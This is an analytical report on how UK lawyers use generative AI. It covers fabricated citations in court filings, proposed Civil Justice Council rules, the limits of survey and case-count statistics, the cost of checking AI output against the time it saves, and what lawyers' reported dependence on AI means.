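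Public prosecutors have made similar mistakes. In July 2026 it emerged that the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two fake cases in written arguments to the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). By November it had cited another. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reported that the court called this "unsatisfactory" but found that it did not affect the outcome. In March, a barrister reported herself to the Bar Standards Board after citing hallucinated cases in the High Court, according to the Inner Temple Library's *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* (2026).

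Judges are also worried about evidence. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, warned in October that AI's ability to generate documents could pose an "existential threat" to the integrity of the appeal system. A forged letter from a relative abroad can be harder to detect than a false citation, because there may be no public record to check it against.

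### Whether new rules are coming

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, is considering whether lawyers need specific rules on AI in court documents. It published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in February 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, the main proposal was that lawyers should declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement. Transcription and spell-checking would not need a declaration.

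New rules look unlikely for most other documents. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* reports that, in a mid-2026 update, the council described a strong consensus that lawyers' existing duties were enough for written arguments and statements of case. The council was still considering safeguards for witness statements, where AI might change what a witness remembers, and it favoured some disclosure of AI use by expert witnesses. The consensus is among respondents to a consultation, one of which was Weightmans, a law firm, and lawyers have a reason to prefer no extra requirements.

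The Civil Justice Council's final report was due later in 2026, but in mid-November its web page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report. A declaration about AI would not have helped much in *Ayinde*, where the barrister denied using AI. Requiring lawyers to attach or link to every authority they cite would be more useful against fabricated citations, though it wouldn't reveal that a real case had been misread.

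The professional bodies have also kept to the existing rules. In August 2026, the SRA reminded firms of their obligations after concerns about false citations, supervision and confidentiality (Dino, 2026, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, stressed in the autumn that they remain accountable when they use AI (Law360, *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*).

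### What the number of known cases can show

The best-known count of court decisions involving AI hallucinations is a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases worldwide, according to the blog of the company Vaquill (2026). The United States accounted for 1,492 of them (68%). The total had been 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it tripled in less than ten months.

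The other 692 cases come from outside the United States, so the UK share must be below 32% and is probably far below. The 100 entries in Lee's UK tracker would be 4.6% of Charlotin's total, but that is only a rough guide because the two collections use different criteria.

In Lee's provisional breakdown of who was responsible, people without a lawyer account for 64% of entries, lawyers or their teams account for 18%, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear. He counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves as people without a lawyer. The employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 45% of the entries.

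Lee warns that these figures are not error rates. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = D × e × r

where D is the number of AI-assisted documents that people file, e is the share that contain a false citation or similar error, and r is the share of those errors that end up in the collection. To learn the error rate e, one would have to divide the recorded cases by both D and r, and nobody knows either.

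The estimated error rate depends heavily on the unknowns. Suppose UK lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in the period that Lee's tracker covers. If one error in ten became a recorded case, his 18 entries involving lawyers would imply 180 errors, or 0.18% of documents. If only one in 100 did, the rate would be 1.8%.

Probably only a small share of errors become recorded cases. Somebody has to notice the error, the judge has to mention it in a written decision, the decision has to be public, and the person keeping the list has to find it. If each of these happened half the time, about 6% of errors would be recorded. Forey's County Court case shows how easily an error can go unreported. The judge accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers without referring her to the regulator, and the High Court learned of the incident from Forey herself.

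For the same reason, Lee's breakdown does not show that people without lawyers are more careless than lawyers. They appear in about 3.6 times as many entries as lawyers do. Their rate of recorded errors would be 14 times as high if they filed a quarter as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers, but slightly lower if they filed four times as many.

A rising count is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI has become less accurate, that more people use it, that judges look up more citations or that Charlotin's readers send him more cases. Lawyers have taken up AI so quickly that the count could rise even if the error rate fell.

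Reports to the SRA have the same limits. The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. That is one for every 4,200 solicitors in England and Wales. *Big spike in competence-related complaints to the SRA* (Hilborne, 2026) found that reports about solicitors' competence rose by 48% to over 4,000 in a year. If the periods are comparable, AI accounts for only about 1% of these reports. But a client who receives wrong advice may never find out, and even a client who does may not know that AI was involved.

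A proper estimate of the error rate would need a random sample of filed documents. Researchers would look up every citation and ask the lawyers, in confidence, which documents they had prepared with AI. The sample would have to be large. If a share p of documents contain an error, the chance that n random documents contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so finding no errors in 1,000 documents would show only that the rate was probably below 0.3%. The study should also include documents prepared without AI for comparison, because lawyers misquoted cases before ChatGPT too.

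### Claims by clients

Clients can sue over an AI error even if no court has criticised it. They normally have to show that the lawyer's work fell below a competent standard and that this caused them a loss. Many fabricated citations cause no loss. In *Ayinde*, the council had given Mr Ayinde accommodation before the wasted costs hearing, so the fake cases did not leave him without a home. But if an AI summary misstates a break clause in a lease, the client may miss the date for leaving and owe years of rent.

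Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths told LexisNexis that mistakes involving AI could lead to negligence claims as well as court sanctions. Gatehouse Chambers calls a new kind of negligence claim inevitable after the Pinsent Masons case. Its prediction is partly marketing, because its article is aimed at solicitors who bring such claims and describes the subject as a "fertile new battleground".

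The best evidence that claims have begun comes from the US. In *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, Snape (2026) reported that seven of 13 insurers covering US lawyers had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. In earlier editions of the annual survey, insurers had asked law firms about AI but had not seen any claims. Because they started from about zero, an increase could mean a single claim. The article doesn't give the number or cost of the claims, and the survey comes from EPIC, an insurance broker that benefits when law firms worry about their cover. Some American clients are probably now claiming over AI errors, but the survey can't show how often, or whether British clients are doing the same.

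### Whether AI leads the public to misread the law

In the LexisNexis survey, 77% of respondents thought AI was causing clients or the general public to misinterpret the law. The share ranged from 72% in medium-sized law firms to 83% among academics, and was 80% at the Bar.

This is lawyers' opinion of other people's understanding, and they have a financial interest in it, since someone satisfied with a free answer from ChatGPT may never hire a solicitor. LexisNexis has one too, because it sells rival tools. One respondent, an associate at a large firm, told LexisNexis that clients had only general tools, "not the tools with the right harness". Yet in the Vals AI comparison, ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal AI tools, though it cited weaker sources. Self-interest can't explain the whole result, since academics had the least to gain from discouraging competition from AI and were the most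 likely to agree, though there were probably few of them, so their lead may be chance.

A bigger problem is that the people lawyers meet may not be typical of everyone who uses AI for legal questions. Suppose AI misleads ten out of 100 people who ask it about the law. Half of those ten later see a lawyer because of the mistake, while only 5% of the other 90 see one. More than half of the AI users whom lawyers met would have been misled, although the true share was 10%. A respondent could also agree with the statement after meeting a single confused client. The 77% is therefore good evidence that lawyers often come across the problem, but it does not measure how common the problem is.

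Court records confirm that AI errors reach tribunals. The appendix to *Ayinde* describes a taxpayer, Mrs Harber, who relied on nine fake tribunal decisions supplied by "a friend in a solicitor's office". She had not known that real decisions were available free online. Another taxpayer, Mr Zzaman, used AI to write an argument that cited real cases, but none supported his points. The tribunal worried that such tools raise people's expectations and waste everyone's time.

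Some lawyers believe AI is also producing more lawsuits. A leader at a large firm told LexisNexis about a "huge increase in litigation", and Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* quotes property lawyers who describe a surge of long and often meritless AI-generated challenges. These are again lawyers' impressions, often from those who represent the landlords or developers facing the challenges. The firm leader said that "not all" the new claims would have merit, which implies that some do. More litigation may benefit people who have a good claim but can't afford a lawyer.

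There is less evidence from the public. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% said they would consider asking AI a legal question instead of asking a solicitor. Nearly a quarter of those who had used AI for advice of any kind said it had given them wrong guidance that caused a real problem, such as a financial loss or a health scare.

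The quarter supports the lawyers less strongly than it seems to, because it is a share of people, not of answers. If each person had asked 20 questions, a 1.4% chance of harm per question would be enough to produce it. The figure covers health, money and relationships as well as law. The 39% describes what people would consider doing, so the survey doesn't show how many have relied on AI in a legal dispute or how they fared.

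People in the survey said they would use AI because it was faster than waiting for an appointment (43%), available at any hour (42%), and free or cheaper than a professional (41%), and 29% thought they could easily verify the advice. Anyone can look up a case on the National Archives website, but a person with no legal training may find it hard to tell whether the case supports the advice.

People who can't check a citation still take a risk by using it in court. Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* describes a trade mark decision under which even inexperienced people have a duty not to put forward fabricated authorities. Honest misunderstandings about what a real case decided should not lead to punishment.

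For someone who can't pay a solicitor, the alternative to AI is often a web search, an overstretched charity like Haringey Law Centre, or nothing. A tenant in England may not know that her landlord normally has to put her deposit in a protection scheme. Learning this from a chatbot helps her, even if the answer gets the deadline wrong and she has to look it up. But if the answer includes a made-up right and she stops paying rent because of it, she is worse off than before.

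Researchers could find out which is more common by giving a group of people the same legal problems, letting half the group use AI and comparing how well each half understood their position. Neither LexisNexis nor Uswitch made that comparison. Lawyers may well be right that AI misleads many of their clients, and the public may still understand the law better with AI than without it.

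## Why lawyers use tools they worry about

In the mid-2026 wave, 94% of respondents used AI for legal work and 83% were concerned about inaccurate or fabricated information. Even if every non-user was concerned, 77% of respondents both used AI and worried about its errors. Between 82% and 88% of users were therefore worried.

Lawyers can distrust an AI tool and still use it, so worrying about AI errors doesn't conflict with using AI. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which means acting on a tool's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it.

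### How many lawyers use AI

LexisNexis's figures for AI use rise at every step, but they count different things.

| Wave | What LexisNexis counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2023 | Generative AI, at least once a month | 11% |
| January 2024 | Generative AI, at least once a month | 26% |
| August–September 2024 | Generative AI "for work purposes" | 41% |
| January 2025 | Generative AI at work | 46% |
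| August 2025 | Generative AI at work | 61% |
| July 2026 | AI for legal work, however rarely | 94% |

In later reports, LexisNexis dates the first wave to July 2023. By September 2024 it had dropped monthly use from its description, but it compared the new 41% directly with the old 11%. By 2026 it had also dropped the word "generative".

Use has grown sharply on any of these measures, but the size of the rise depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In the 2023 wave, LexisNexis also found that 36% of respondents had used generative AI at some point, at work or privately, compared with 11% who used it monthly. A question about any use at work would therefore probably have produced a figure between 11% and 36%, so the rise to 94% was probably between 58 and 83 percentage points. On the older monthly measure, the 2026 figure would be between 74%, the share using AI every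 week, and 94%.

The last increase is the hardest to interpret, because the figure rose 33 points in 11 months. In the winter between those two surveys, LexisNexis reported that 65% used AI for legal research, but gave no total for all uses. By July 2026 that share was 69%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Lawyers may have taken up AI very quickly in the autumn of 2025, but the broader wording may also have brought in many occasional users whom the earlier question missed. A fifth of the 2026 respondents used AI less than once a week.

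A 94% figure had also appeared a year earlier, with a different meaning. New Law Journal's *Lawyers love AI, LexisNexis research shows* (2025) reported that 94% of firms planned to adopt AI, up from 85%. LexisNexis had surveyed lawyers, not firms, and those figures match the shares left after excluding lawyers who said they had no plans to adopt AI.

### Has using AI made lawyers less worried?

LexisNexis concludes that using AI tools "has done little to alleviate concerns", but it has not published a comparison that tests this. To do so, it would have to compare users with similar non-users, or question the same lawyers before and after they started using AI.

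An increase in overall concern can't show whether using AI reassures lawyers. Suppose that using AI makes lawyers ten percentage points less likely to worry. In August 2025, when 61% used it and 77% were concerned, 73% of users and 83% of non-users would have been concerned. In 2026, with 94% using it and 83% concerned, the figures would be 82% and 92%. In this example, AI use reassures lawyers considerably, but something else, such as news of court cases, raises concern by nine points in both groups and hides the effect.

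LexisNexis has the data to compare the answers of the 34% who used AI daily with those of the 20% who used it less than weekly. That comparison would have a margin of error of about nine points. Publishing the answers of non-users would be less informative, because there were only about 33 of them and the margin on a comparison with users would be around 13 points.

The published results for types of workplace show no consistent relationship between AI use and worry. Barristers were the least likely to use AI weekly and the most likely to worry. In August 2025, public sector lawyers used generative AI less than other respondents but also worried slightly less. At large firms, according to LexisNexis' *21 AI stats all private practice lawyers need to know*, 80% of lawyers used AI for research and 85% were concerned about false information. Both figures are above the averages for January 2026,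 when LexisNexis seems to have collected them. Even a consistent pattern would not have shown how use affects worry, because the worried lawyers at a large firm might be the ones who rarely use AI.

### Why the same people use AI and worry

Lawyers who use AI may worry about errors because they see them. If so, daily users should worry more than occasional ones, lawyers who check the output carefully should worry most, and lawyers' concern should grow after they start using AI. This explanation is plausible, but LexisNexis has not published the comparisons needed to test it.

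Legal Cheek links the survey to a series of blunders, including fabricated citations by the US firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which apologised to a New York judge. If news of such cases caused the worry, it should affect users and non-users alike, and concern should jump after prominent rulings. The timing gives this explanation little support. The High Court issued its *Ayinde* ruling in June 2025. In August, 77% of lawyers were concerned, compared with 76% a year earlier. The share had risen to 82% by the winter, so any effect of the news would have been slow.

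Enthusiasts probably adopted AI first, and more cautious colleagues followed. This would increase the number of worried users without anyone changing their mind. If so, lawyers who started recently should worry more than those who started in 2023. But this can't explain a rise in concern among all lawyers, because the cautious ones already counted as worried before they started using AI.

Some respondents may be worried about other people's mistakes. If so, worry should have little to do with a lawyer's own use of AI, and supervisors should worry most. There is good evidence that lawyers worry about colleagues. Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation* reports that 69% of 873 UK lawyers feared that new lawyers lacked skills in verification and checking sources. But Legal Futures' *AI use gaining ground rapidly across legal profession* describes the August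 2025 concern as one that respondents themselves would end up relying on false information by using AI. If that description reflects the survey question, respondents in at least that wave were asked about their own work.

One reason worried lawyers keep using AI is pressure from employers. Jonathan Kewley, a partner at Clifford Chance, told LexisNexis in 2024 that the firm had begun asking people who weren't using AI why not. By mid-2026, 46% of respondents thought their career would suffer if their organisation failed to embrace AI fully. Fewer lawyers used AI in the public sector, where only 10% had thought so in 2025. Barristers use AI least, perhaps partly because most have no employer to press them, although court advocacy also offers fewer tasks to hand over.

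The other reason is that AI can be worth using even when it makes mistakes.

### When AI saves time despite its errors

AI saves time on a task if

D > P + V + C

where D is the time needed to draft unaided, P the time spent prompting, V the time spent checking and C the time spent correcting. The minutes in this table are illustrative.

| | Ten-page services agreement | Written argument citing 15 cases |
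|---|---|---|
| Drafting unaided | 180 | 300 |
| Prompting | 15 | 20 |
| Checking the text | 60 | 180 (12 per case) |
| Searching for missed cases | – | 90 |
| Correcting | 30 | 40 |
| Total with AI | 105 | 330 |
| Time saved | 75 | −30 |

AI saves time on the agreement because an experienced solicitor can judge most clauses by reading them, but it loses time on the argument because she has to open and read every case. The break-even point is ten minutes per case, so a tool with reliable links could make AI worthwhile here too. The table also shows why she might be tempted to skip the search for missed cases. Skipping it turns a loss of 30 minutes into a saving of an hour, and nobody could tell from the finished document that she had done so.

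An in-house leader told LexisNexis that reviewing AI output sometimes takes "as long as if you drafted it yourself". When that happens, V equals D in the formula, and the lawyer loses the time spent on prompting and correcting. But the leader said "sometimes", and a team that saves 75 minutes on most documents and loses 30 on a few still saves time overall.

Yuvaraj (2025) suggests more generally in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need for checking, so its net value to lawyers will often be negligible. He calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that he offers no new empirical evidence for it. His argument is strongest for work that depends on many sources, and weaker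 for contracts, routine letters, and work a partner would have had to check anyway because a trainee drafted it.

Time isn't the only cost, because checking misses some errors. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a client deciding whether a law firm may use AI on a matter. The client allows it if

b − ρv ≥ 0, or equivalently v ≤ b/ρ

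where b is the expected benefit, v is the value at stake and ρ is the expected loss per pound at stake. If AI saves £300 and the client thinks it adds a one in 1,000 chance of losing everything at stake, the client should allow it on matters worth up to £300,000. A client who thinks the risk is twice as high should still allow it up to £150,000.

The same reasoning applies to a lawyer's own choice, and it probably best explains the apparent conflict in the survey. Worry changes which tasks a lawyer gives to AI, but even a very worried lawyer may still give it some. Zhang and colleagues assume this rule and do not test it. They also hold the benefit fixed, although AI may save more on a large matter than on a small one. The rule fits one survey result badly, because legal research was the most common use of AI, at 69%, even though invented cases are most obviously a danger there. The result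 would fit better if most of these lawyers treated the output as a list of cases to read.

### How much lawyers check

LexisNexis has not published how many of its respondents check AI output or how they check it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-generated briefs because they lose more by not checking than by checking. It supports this with examples of court sanctions and certification rules, which show that courts want lawyers to check but don't show that lawyers do.

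The argument also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that checking a document takes £150 worth of time, that 18% of unchecked documents contain a false citation, and that a penalty costs £10,000. If one in ten of those with false citations leads to a penalty, the expected cost of not checking is £180, and a purely self-interested lawyer would narrowly choose to check. If only one in 100 does, the expected cost is £18 and she wouldn't. The incentive is weaker still for private advice, which no judge or opponent may ever read. Professional pride and the fear of losing a career presumably make many lawyers check anyway.

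The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026). The students rated how often they compared AI citations with a law report or legal database, on a scale up to five. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, and those who never had averaged 2.8. John and colleagues interpret this as students learning to check after a bad experience. But a student who never looks up citations will rarely discover a false one, so the gap could appear even if bad experiences changed nobody's habits. The students also volunteered to take part and reported their own behaviour, and they may check more or less often than qualified UK lawyers.

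Although 81.6% of the students knew that citing invented cases could amount to contempt of court, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

### Training, policies and who is in charge

AI training and written policies have become more common in UK legal organisations. In January 2024, 11% of respondents told LexisNexis that their organisation had provided AI training in response to generative AI, and 11% that it had developed a policy. By September 2024, the figures were 18% and 24%. Legal Support Network's *Will your best lawyers leave without AI?* reports that in August 2025, 24% of lawyers had received appropriate training and 28% had a clear, usable policy. The later questions were stricter, because a lawyer can receive training and find it useless. One public sector lawyer told LexisNexis that despite the training at work, "I still have little knowledge of how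 it works". In the public sector, only 13% reported appropriate training and 18% a policy that was easy to follow.

In October 2026 LexisNexis published more answers from the same 543 respondents, on who manages the use of AI. Hilborne (2026), in *Law firms and in-house teams face "AI governance gap"*, reports that 38% named the IT team, 34% risk and compliance, and 31% executive leadership. Two in five named a single owner, almost as many named several, and 18% said there was "no clear owner".

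That 18% probably overstates the share of organisations where nobody is in charge, since a junior lawyer may not know who is. The question also makes little sense for a self-employed barrister. But having someone in charge doesn't mean that anyone checks the work. An IT team can approve a product's security without being able to judge whether it describes a case correctly.

LexisNexis warned in its previous survey that organisations reviewed AI output to varying standards. It gave no survey result on review, and seems to have inferred this from the 17% who said AI was embedded in their strategy and operations. That share had risen to 29% by July 2026, ranging from 57% in large firms to 3% at the Bar. But embedding AI in strategy doesn't show how well an organisation reviews the output, and a sole practitioner with no strategy may review it carefully.

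Written policies can also fail. Williams describes an American case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams attributes this to such policies requiring verification without specifying how much a particular tool and task need. It is just as possible that the lawyer ignored a clear instruction. Better evidence on error rates would solve the problem of vague policies, but not the problem of lawyers ignoring clear ones.

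### Time savings after checking

Most figures on time savings are lawyers' own impressions. *The mentorship gap*, LexisNexis's January 2026 research, found that 65% said they were faster with legal AI tools and 31% said the quality of their work was higher. In an earlier LexisNexis survey of American users, 74% expected to save "up to 7 hours a week" on research, a phrase that also covers much smaller savings. More firms are trying to measure the effect. Brown reports that 54% of private practice firms using AI judged its success by time saved, up from 46% in January 2025. Firms will overstate the benefit unless they subtract the time spent on checking and correcting.

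Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis report* was sceptical about the August 2025 results. Only 11% of lawyers said they used generative AI heavily in their daily work, so it was unclear where the reported savings came from. Light use can still save time on a few suitable tasks, but probably not enough to transform a working week.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises three from 2024 and 2025:

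- With GPT-4, 59 law students drafted documents much faster, with little or no change in quality.
- Among 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work.
- Four software lawyers saved substantial time when checking dataset licences, but the researchers did not measure the change in accuracy.

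The paper also reports a new randomised trial in which a purpose-built assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing uncontested debt cases. It says this may be the first study to show both gains on a legal task, which suggests that the earlier evidence was limited.

The difference between highlights and summaries fits the formula. A highlight takes the reader to the original words, so it takes almost no time to check, but fully checking a summary means reading the document. In the LexisNexis survey, 62% of respondents used AI to summarise documents. Newer models may write better summaries than 2024 models did, but checking them takes just as long.

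The times measured in these experiments included only as much checking as people chose to do. A student submitting an assignment to a researcher risks much less than a solicitor signing a court document, and may check less. The time saved is therefore likely to be smaller when lawyers check as *Ayinde* requires, and for some tasks there may be no saving.

### Whether reviewing by risk catches the errors

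The law firms LexisNexis quotes recommend matching the amount of review to the risk. Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland says that AI uses involving client data, confidential information, legal advice or autonomous software need more scrutiny, while low-risk ones can move faster. Tony Randle of Shoosmiths wants lawyers to be able to retrace every step from the source to the answer. Gerrit Beckhaus of Freshfields wants the workflow to include review by an accountable, qualified lawyer.

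This is sensible because nobody has time to check everything equally. How well it works depends on what the reviewer does at each level. Each kind of review in the table includes the ones to its left.

| Error | Reading the draft | Opening every cited source | Researching the question afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Unlikely to catch it | Catches it | Catches it |
| False quotation | Unlikely | Catches it, with a text search | Catches it |
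| Unsupported proposition | Only if the reader knows the case | Catches it, if she reads enough of the case | Catches it |
| Law that is out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction | Only if she knows the area | Sometimes | Usually |
| Omitted authority | Only if she knows the area | Rarely | Usually |

Tracing an answer back to its sources, as Randle suggests, would catch most errors of the first three kinds but not omissions. Finding omissions means redoing the research, which removes most of the time saved, so it is practical only for the most important matters.

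Software could lower the costs in the middle column, but the best system Liu and colleagues tested had an F1 score of only 68.8%, so it can't replace a human reader. Lawyers also can't safely focus on the answers the AI seems unsure about. John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 contract problems and found that 31.7% of Meta AI's verdicts and 6.7% of ChatGPT's were wrong even though the chatbot rated its confidence at nine or ten out of ten.

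Patel's categories also combine different dangers. Client data requires care about where the information goes, whether or not the answer is right. The risk of a piece of work can also change after someone has reviewed it. A trainee's quick answer for a colleague looks low-risk, but becomes high-risk if the colleague pastes it into a letter to a judge. Firms would then need to review it again for its new use.

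To set the right level, a firm also needs to know how often each error occurs, how often reviewers miss it, and how much harm it does. Suppose that 18% of memos contain a false citation and reviewers catch 95% of those. Suppose also that 5% of memos omit an important case and reviewers catch only 10% of those. About 0.9% of memos would then go out with a false citation and 4.5% with an omission. A firm that judged the danger by newspaper stories about fake cases would spend its time on the smaller problem. It could measure how often each error gets through by having a second lawyer research a random sample of finished memos from scratch.

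## What it means to be dependent on AI

In the mid-2026 wave, 10% of respondents said they were dependent on AI to do their jobs, and 52% were concerned about becoming too reliant on it. At least 42% therefore worried about reliance without calling themselves dependent. LexisNexis published no definition of "dependent" or "reliant", and lawyers could reasonably have understood them in several ways.

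### Dependence, over-reliance and loss of skill

A lawyer depends on AI if she could not do her job properly without it. She over-relies on AI if she accepts its output more readily than its accuracy justifies. She has lost skill if using AI has left her less able to do the work herself. A lawyer can use AI often without any of these being true of her.

| Lawyer | Dependent | Over-reliant | Has lost skill | Would call herself dependent |
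|---|---|---|---|---|
| An in-house lawyer carefully reviews 40 contracts a week with AI and could review only 15 without it | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| An associate reads every case that AI finds but can no longer find cases without it | Yes | No | Yes | If she has noticed |
| A solicitor sends out AI-written letters unread, though she could write them herself | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
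| A barrister uses AI every day to tidy up her notes | No | No | No | No |

The in-house lawyer is as capable as ever, but her employer has set a workload that assumes AI, and a week without AI would leave her 25 contracts behind. The associate may not realise how much she has forgotten until her software fails. The solicitor could truthfully deny being dependent, because she could stop using AI tomorrow. Yet she is the most likely of the four to send a client bad advice. The remedies also differ, since the in-house lawyer needs a backup system or fewer contracts, the associate needs practice, and the solicitor needs to read her letters before sending them.

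The 10% is therefore a poor guide to how many lawyers trust AI too much. They are probably mostly people with workloads like the in-house lawyer's, though LexisNexis has published nothing to confirm this. Some dependent lawyers may also have denied being dependent. In its report on barristers in the August 2025 wave, LexisNexis wrote that using AI still carried "a stigma of cutting corners".

In the survey, 34% of respondents used AI every day but only 10% said they were dependent on it, so at least seven in ten daily users did not consider themselves dependent.

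Over-reliance is harder to measure than dependence because it requires knowing how accurate the AI is. Williams argues that nobody yet has the evidence to match reliance on legal AI to its reliability. Extreme cases are still easy to recognise. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred an AI model's rent calculation to undisputed documents. The officials could presumably have read the documents, so they over-relied on the model without depending on it.

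### Dependence on other software

Lawyers already depend on plenty of technology. Artificial Lawyer suggests that wanting AI may be no different from wanting Microsoft Word, a computer, a desk and a chair. Most lawyers would quickly fall behind if they had to write by hand, but depending on word processors does little harm because they seldom fail and do not determine what a document says about the law.

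Many lawyers already depend on legal databases and would struggle to research a question in printed indexes. Few people regard that as a serious loss, because databases are nearly always available. A database search can miss an important judgment, which does the same damage as an AI answer that omits it. But a lawyer who finds a judgment in a database still has to read it and work out what it means. Lawyers can also use AI for that work, so it replaces the skills they need to catch its mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) raises the same concern about inexperienced workers, who may never develop the skills to supervise AI if they rely on it while learning.

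Artificial Lawyer called the survey results "manna from heaven" for legal AI companies, because their customers "are not going anywhere". A firm that plans its workload around AI will find it harder to refuse a price rise. LexisNexis benefits from lawyers' dependence on both databases and AI.

### Who called themselves dependent

LexisNexis gave these figures for the mid-2026 wave.

| Workplace | Dependent | Practice area | Dependent |
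|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 15% | Commercial and corporate | 14% |
| In-house teams | 13% | Regulatory and compliance | 12% |
| Small firms | 9% | Family | 6% |
| Public sector | 7% | Property | 5% |
| The Bar | 6% | Personal injury and clinical negligence | 4% |

The survey report gave no figures for medium-sized firms or academics. Because the group sizes are unknown, the differences between groups prove very little. If 100 respondents worked at large firms, their 15% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 22%, a range that includes the overall figure of 10%. If 50 barristers took part, their 6% is three people, and a method suited to small counts gives a range of about 1% to 17%. If 25 personal injury lawyers took part, their 4% is one person.

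To rule out chance as the cause of the gap between large and small firms, LexisNexis would have needed about 224 respondents from each. That would be 448 of its 543 respondents, leaving only 95 for medium-sized firms, in-house teams, the public sector, the Bar and universities.

The pattern may still be real, because it roughly follows how often each group uses AI. Weekly use was 89% in-house, 78% at large firms, 68% at small firms and in the public sector, and 52% at the Bar. The results by practice area may not be separate evidence, because commercial lawyers often work at large firms or in-house, so the same people may have produced both patterns.

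### Whether dependence has grown

LexisNexis writes that the 10% shows "a clear shift towards AI-dependence". One figure can't show a shift, and LexisNexis has not published an earlier figure for dependence.

The nearest comparison is from August 2025, when 11% of lawyers said they used generative AI heavily for day-to-day work, according to Legal IT Insider. In-house lawyers were the most likely to say so, followed by those at small firms. Legal Futures reported that the share at large and medium-sized firms was less than half that at small firms. LexisNexis published separate figures for the Bar and the public sector.

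| | Relied heavily on AI, August 2025 | Dependent on AI, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 11% | 10% |
| Large firms | 7% | 15% |
| In-house teams | Highest of any group | 13% |
| Small firms | Over 14% | 9% |
| Public sector | 3% | 7% |
| The Bar | 8% | 6% |

The table's two columns don't show whether dependence rose or fell. Read as a trend, they would mean that dependence doubled at large firms, fell by about a third at small ones and slipped slightly overall in a year when AI use rose sharply, which is hard to believe. The two questions also differed, and a lawyer can be dependent on AI without using it heavily. A sole practitioner might use ChatGPT for letters all day and manage perfectly well without it, while an associate at a large firm might use AI only a few times a month, for big document reviews, but be unable to meet those deadlines without it. Chance could also have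 had a large effect on the results for the small groups.

LexisNexis was more careful about the 2025 figures. It called the low rate of heavy use among barristers and public sector lawyers a "double-edged sword", because heavy use might indicate complacency but light use might indicate fear of the technology.

A better argument that dependence has grown is that in mid-2023, only 11% of respondents used generative AI at least once a month. People who use a tool less often than that can hardly depend on it to do their jobs, and most of the monthly users had only just started. Dependence was therefore probably close to zero. Some increase since then is very likely, but this doesn't show when it happened or whether it is continuing.

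### Why another survey found 87%

In July 2026 the news site Lawyers Weekly published *87% of in-house teams couldn't work without AI* (Robbie, 2026). The figure came from a study by Legora, which sells legal AI. By comparison, 13% of in-house lawyers told LexisNexis they were dependent on AI.

Much of the gap comes from the wording. In Legora's own report, 87% of respondents said removing Legora "would be disruptive to daily work". A day without email would also disrupt most legal departments, but they would get through it. Robbie's article changed "disruptive" to "essential" in the text and to "couldn't work without" in the headline.

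The sample also differed. Legora's figure comes from interviews with 30 of its customers in nine countries, so 87% is 26 people. *In-house legal teams see AI returns in Legora study* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that every company had annual revenue above $1bn, and 57% of participants worked at organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Customers who had found the product useless would probably have cancelled and so been left out of the sample. Even a random sample of 30 people would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

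Legora also had a reason to want a high figure. Its chief executive, Max Junestrand, said AI in a legal department should be something a team "can no longer imagine working without". An independent analyst, Ari Kaplan, conducted the interviews, but the participants knew they were talking about a supplier's product.

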